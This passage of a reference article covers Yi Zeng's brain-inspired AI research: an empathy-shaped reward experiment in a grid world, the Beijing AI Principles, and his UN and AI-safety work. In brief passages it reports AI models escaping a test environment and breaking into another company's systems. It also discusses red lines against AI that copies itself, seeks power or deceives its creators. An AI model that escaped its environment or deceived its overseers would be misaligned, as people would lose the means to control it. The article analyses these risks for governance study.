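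Two terms turn the estimates into a motive. In both, a is an action, ∅ means doing nothing, s is the agent's situation, s′ is the other person's, and the average runs over all the imaginary goals:

side-effect penalty P = average of |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

empathy term E = average of Qᵢ(s′, a) − Qᵢ(s′, ∅)

The agent learns from a total reward that combines these with the ordinary one, R:

total = (R − αP + βE) / ((α + β)/2)

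In an illustrative case with three imaginary goals, breaking a vat raises the trapped person's estimates by 3, 1 and 5, so E is 3. It changes the agent's own estimates by −0.5, +0.2 and −0.1. Only the losses count, so P is 0.2. With α and β both set to 10, the total is (−0.01 − 2 + 30)/10, or about 2.8, which gives the agent a strong reason to break the vat. If the vat is empty, E is 0 and the total is about −0.2, so the agent is better off leaving it alone.

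Tong and colleagues tested the two terms separately and together in six layouts. The first four rows below give the share of people rescued, and the last two give the share of vats left intact when nobody was trapped.

| Layout | Ordinary reward only | With penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person on the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Person off to the side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
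| C-shaped layout, person trapped | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Rescue requires a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Empty vat on the direct route | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | 49.9% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 66.6% |

In the first row, the ordinary agent rescued almost everyone, but only because the vat was in its way, so a rescue does not by itself show that an agent was motivated to help. When the person was off to the side, the ordinary agent rescued nobody, while the agent with both terms made a detour to help. Empathy DQN, an earlier method that judges another's situation by the agent's own task, also did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

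Tong and colleagues describe their agent as avoiding needless damage in all six layouts, but the last row shows that it broke a third of the vats on average in the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped. The figures are averages over six training runs, so the agent may have learned to spare the vats in some runs and not in others.

Spiking neurons had little to do with the success. The main network was conventional, though a version with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons also performed well. Tong and colleagues say the method doesn't depend on the type of network. The argument for empathy in AI therefore doesn't require spiking neurons.

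This is still the lab's best evidence for its safety claim, because the agent learned to rescue people without a specific reward for rescue. But the researchers decided that it should value other people's prospects, and how much. When they set both weights to 1, the agent went back to smashing empty vats for a shortcut. Its measure of another person's good is also crude. It treats having more options as better, so it would probably rescue even someone who was hiding in a vat on purpose.

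### From a grid to a superintelligence

In the 2025 super co-alignment paper, Zeng and colleagues cite the vat study as an early demonstration of moral intuition and reasoning driven by empathy. Tong and colleagues are more modest, writing that their environment is not complex enough and that the mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding human morality. Their description fits the experiment better. The design is sensible but far from moral reasoning, because the agent maximises a number that includes an estimate of someone else's prospects.

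The experiments also do not show that such a motive would last under pressure. The agent in the vat world sees the entire grid, the trapped person never moves, and the agent has no overseer to deceive. A powerful AI would meet people whose wishes conflict and change, and it might gain a lot by misreading them. Misjudging what people want would then matter far more than breaking a vat. Zeng and colleagues propose instilling empathy early and keeping external oversight throughout. That is a reasonable precaution, but no experiment here tests whether an agent's empathy survives as the agent becomes more capable.

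The claim that a self has to come first also has a problem. If language models can already work out and exploit false beliefs, as the research cited in the 2025 paper indicates, then some of what the lab calls the social self can appear without a robot body or a mirror test. Zeng and colleagues would presumably reply that these models process information without understanding it. But their own robots and agents are also judged by what they do, so that reply would need evidence of understanding beyond correct behaviour, which the lab has not supplied. On this view, language models may lack the motive to help, and the vat study suggests that researchers can add a simple one directly.

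### Negative behaviour in language models

Zeng made the same argument about language models at a forum in Beijing on 25 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (China News Service, 2026), he called AI a mirror of human society, because a language model's behaviour reflects the statistics of the internet text it learned from rather than values it formed itself. He said his team had catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models.

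That is less than 17% of the list, and Zeng concluded that many potential risks have yet to surface. The figure alone doesn't establish that, nor does it show that the risk is low. The news report doesn't name a study, the models or the test set, or explain when a behaviour counts as present. A model that lies once in a thousand conversations could get the same mark as one that lies in half of them. The total also depends on how finely the team divided its categories, and it doesn't measure severity.

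The low count is also hard to reconcile with the mirror comparison. If models reflect what people write, and people write about all 176 behaviours, more of them should appear. Safety training may suppress some, the tests may fail to bring out others, and some may require a body, a social position or a long relationship that a chatbot does not have. The explanation matters because suppressed behaviour could return when a user gets round the training, and behaviour that requires a body might first appear in robots.

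Zeng told the forum that scattered defences cannot cover every risk, and he again called for building self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy into the model, alongside external governance. The catalogue could help researchers test that proposal by adding an empathy mechanism to a language model and comparing how often each behaviour appears with and without it, as Tong and colleagues did in their vat experiment.

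## The Beijing AI Principles and Zeng's international work

Zeng called for external governance of AI years before he compared language models to a mirror. He led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, published on 25 May 2019, and has since advised UN bodies and signed several international statements on AI risk. Documents can show what he proposed and whom he advised, but rarely whether anyone acted differently as a result.

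### The principles of May 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute backed by China's science ministry, led the release of the principles. The original text, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA, a second institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance as endorsers. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. But the original text and Xinhua's launch report, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), list the alliance those companies belonged to, not the companies themselves, and an alliance's endorsement is a weaker commitment than a signature from each company. Zeng directed BAAI's AI ethics centre, though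 Xinhua calls him the director of BAAI itself.

The fifteen principles are each a few sentences long. Seven concern research and development. Developers should serve humanity, respect privacy, dignity and freedom, reduce discrimination, and make their systems easier to explain and audit. Three concern use. Users should understand a system well enough to avoid misusing it, and the people it affects should give informed consent and have access to training. The other five concern governance and include a call for caution about applications that could have a huge effect on employment.

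To control risk, the Beijing AI Principles call on developers to keep improving the reliability, robustness and controllability of their systems, so that data, the systems themselves and their surroundings are protected. The principles set no threshold for any of these qualities, so a developer can't use them to decide whether a particular system is safe enough to release.

The principle on cooperation calls for work across disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race". It names "Optimizing Symbiosis" as the guiding philosophy. This is an early form of the idea behind super co-alignment, though in 2019 AI was still supposed to conform to human values rather than help shape them.

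The principle on long-term planning encourages research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. TechNode saw this as a point in the document's favour. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had published its own AI principles three days earlier, and TechNode found them blander. But the Beijing drafters didn't ask anyone to slow down or stop, and in another principle they warned against governance that hinders the proper use of AI.

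### The national principles of June 2019

Twenty-three days later, a government expert committee published a different set of principles, which online summaries often confuse with the first. The Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee in March 2019 under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translates the principles in full and lists the committee's seven members. Zeng is one of them, which probably adds to the confusion. Two others came from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii.

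| | Beijing AI Principles | National governance principles |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 25 May 2019 | 17 June 2019 |
| Issued by | BAAI, with universities, institutes and an industry alliance | Expert committee set up by the science ministry |
| Zeng's role | Lead drafter | One of seven committee members |
| Form | 15 principles in three groups | 8 principles in one list |
| Most advanced AI | Names AGI and superintelligence | Refers to "increasingly advanced AI" |
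| Accountability | Systems should become more accountable | Calls for a mechanism that sets out who is responsible |
| Penalties | None | None |

The national principles have more official weight. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes them as a central government document but calls them "aspirational". The wording is firmer in places, such as where the committee wants to prohibit abuse and malicious applications. The committee also wants international cooperation to respect each country's own approach to governing AI, which gives other governments little ground to object to what China does at home.

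### Principles and practice

TechNode thought the drafters of the Beijing AI Principles had probably written in good faith, but found the text hard to take seriously given how China was using AI. The article describes mass surveillance aimed at certain ethnic groups. It also describes a 2018 paper, funded by a Chinese state science foundation, on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity, and notes that Alibaba had just brought its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 biometric cameras.

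These examples date from before the principles or from the same month, so they aren't evidence that an endorser broke a promise. But they show how much would have had to change, since a police force can't obtain informed consent from people it secretly profiles by ethnicity.

TechNode also complained that the principles lacked concrete steps, which it said was true of AI principles everywhere. The drafters had partly anticipated this, because one of the fifteen principles calls for more detailed guidelines for particular fields. Carnegie Council also credits Zeng with leading the drafting and "grounding" of the principles. But neither set requires organisations to report what they have done or provides for an inspector. An endorser could have ignored the text without anyone finding out, and it would be hard to tell whether the principles caused any improvement in an endorser's conduct.

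In April 2023, Zeng's centres published *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*, an anonymous online survey of 566 people in China. About 91% of respondents wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large AI model used in social services, as did 81% of those who worked on large models.

The same respondents disagreed about a six-month pause in AI development. About 33% supported some kind of pause, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would not work. The survey can't be treated as representative of Chinese opinion, because the sample leaned towards people who already knew about large models. The question about a mandatory framework was also easy to agree with, since it didn't mention costs or who would enforce it.

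### United Nations work

Zeng's most prominent appearance was at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 18 July 2023. The Council's official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), lists him and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as briefers under rule 39. That rule lets the Council invite people to give it information, so Zeng spoke as an expert, separately from China's ambassador.

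Zeng's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) is more specific than the Beijing principles. He asked for sufficient and effective human control over all AI-enabled weapons, and pointed out that a person overloaded with information does not provide such control. He argued that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and that governments should not automate their negotiations with one another. He also suggested that the Security Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, because experts might reach agreement more easily than diplomats. The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* criticizes the speakers for not distinguishing between narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, but notes that Zeng at least mentioned superintelligence.

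Three months later, on 26 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General announced a 39-member advisory body on the risks, opportunities and international governance of AI. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Zeng, one of two members from Chinese institutions, as director of the brain-inspired lab, so the UN presented him as a scientist rather than an ethics official.

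*Yi Zeng*, a profile from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also lists him as a member of UNESCO's ad hoc expert group on AI ethics and the World Health Organization's expert group on AI for health, without dates for either. Business Chief's *These are the five most influential people in AI in Asia* credits him with helping to develop UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It is hard to separate his contribution to these groups from that of the other members.

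Zeng has a continuing interest in military AI. He is a non-resident senior fellow at UNIDIR and founded a network on defence AI and arms control. *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a profile by the Dutch security think tank HCSS, also lists him as a commissioner of GC REAIM, an international commission on responsible military AI.

### Safety statements and dialogues

Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, and is listed there as director of the lab. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) names him with Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University.

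The evidence that he also called for a pause is second-hand. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety institute, names Zeng as a signatory. He may well have signed, but his centre's survey about the letter doesn't say that he did.

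His part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, is better documented. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks him as a signatory of three joint statements:

- Oxford, October 2023, which called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance.
- Beijing, March 2024, which proposed red lines for AI development.
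- Venice, September 2024, which called for emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers and research on verifying both.

The page doesn't mark Zeng as a signatory of the July 2025 statement from Shanghai. It doesn't mark Geoffrey Hinton or Andrew Yao either, although both took part, so the missing label is weak evidence that Zeng didn't sign.

The Beijing statement is the most demanding of the three. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The red line on deception is awkward for Zeng's lab because the lab works on theory of mind. Its grid-world agents are nowhere near crossing it, but a much more capable successor could approach the line, and its builders' good intentions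 would not exempt it.

In April 2025, SCAI listed Zeng as a participant in the Singapore conference on priorities for AI safety research. By July 2025, according to *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025), he was co-leading an AI safety programme for the World Internet Conference with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The two also co-led the November 2026 report.

### Human control and living AI

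At the World Peace Forum on 4 July 2026, Zeng repeated part of his 2023 Security Council briefing almost word for word. Guancha quotes him as warning that AI could still replace humans and drive them extinct, because people have not yet found a way to stop it from exploiting their weaknesses. In the briefing, this was his short-term argument, and his long-term argument was that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity, which might take decades to do.

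The short-term argument is missing a step between manipulating people and killing all of them. Other parts of the 2023 briefing suggest a possible link. Zeng was worried about disinformation between countries, automated diplomacy and AI in nuclear decisions, which together could lead a deceived government into a catastrophic war. He didn't make this connection himself, and even a nuclear war might not cause extinction.

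He also told the forum that no AI can be mathematically proved safe, no matter how people build it. Guancha's Chinese wording literally means "possibly safe", but this is most likely a slip for "provably safe", because he went on to say that no AI will ever be completely safe. He therefore concluded that people should never use AI to make decisions for them.

That goes too far as a general rule. Nobody has a mathematical proof that a surgeon or an aircraft is safe, and people sensibly rely on both. The argument is much stronger for irreversible decisions, such as a nuclear launch, where even a small chance of error is too much.

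Zeng's warning about AI agents is more persuasive. He said that people lose control when they choose to give up their responsibility, and that this could begin with agents that act on a user's behalf. On this view, people can lose control without a machine rebelling, as when office staff stop making decisions themselves and approve everything their agent proposes.

Zeng also made a weaker claim that day. Guancha reports that he cited research that two or three years of generative AI had made human brains "flatter" and loosened the connections between their regions, moving people closer to monkeys and mice. The article doesn't identify the research. Taken literally, the claim would need extraordinary evidence, and it is odd coming from someone who runs a brain simulation lab.

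Zeng's insistence on human decisions is hard to reconcile with the lab's aim of building living, moral AI that shares a society with people. One possible explanation is that the two concern different kinds of AI. He told the Security Council that current AI models have no "I" and can't be trusted as responsible agents. An AI with a self and empathy might then deserve more trust. He also told the Council that people may need to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment before a superintelligence has reason to protect them, which is close to the lab's idea of symbiosis.

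But his 2026 remarks rule that answer out, at least in part. If no AI can be proved safe however people build it, then a brain-inspired one can't be either. In the 2025 paper on super co-alignment, people keep the final decisions even after AI has acquired empathy. This is the closest Zeng's work comes to a reconciliation, since it calls for building moral AI without relying on its morality alone. That makes sense as a safety policy, but it is less clear how an AI could be a full member of society, with dignity and a right to exist, if humans can always overrule it.

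### Zeng and the Chinese state

Zeng told *Time* that he is "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees", according to Business Chief. An obvious criticism is that he advises the state whose use of AI his principles would restrain. The best reply is that outsiders have less chance of changing that state's behaviour. TechNode argued similarly in 2019 that no norm on AI can be effective without China.

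Some evidence suggests that scientists like Zeng influenced Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces China's official interest in AI safety to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It concludes that prominent Chinese figures who joined international efforts, including the extinction statement, helped make safety a legitimate policy priority, though still one below economic growth. This finding is about a group, so Zeng can take only part of the credit.

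Official policy is now close to his position on human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 2024 government-backed framework that warned of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines under which users should keep the final say over an AI agent's decisions, and in July President Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control. The latest version of the framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists preventing loss of control as one of its five principles but still puts innovation first.

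This agreement makes Zeng's independence harder to judge, because the government already accepts what he says about loss of control. Whether he criticises surveillance inside China would be a better test, but his Security Council briefing dealt with weapons, disinformation and diplomacy and did not mention it.

Beijing-AISI, the institute Zeng founded, is separate from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the national body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that leading Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA at the French AI summit in early 2025. 4o4 AI's *Promising signals on AI governance from China*, a summary of the MIRI memo, names Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders, along with Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. It is not established whether Beijing-AISI and CnAISDA have a formal relationship.

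Some American analysts, including researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), are more suspicious of the science itself and see Chinese brain-inspired research as part of a state drive for general AI. Much of that description fits Zeng's lab, given its state funding and its hopes for BORN. But this doesn't make the lab central to China's effort. Its code is public, its results are modest, and China's leading models are conventional networks built by companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

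In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI, the institute that launched the Beijing principles, to the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology. The listing makes cooperation, which the principles call for, harder for BAAI. It is poor evidence about Zeng's lab or the drafters' motives, because BAAI is a separate institution and the listing came almost six years after the principles.
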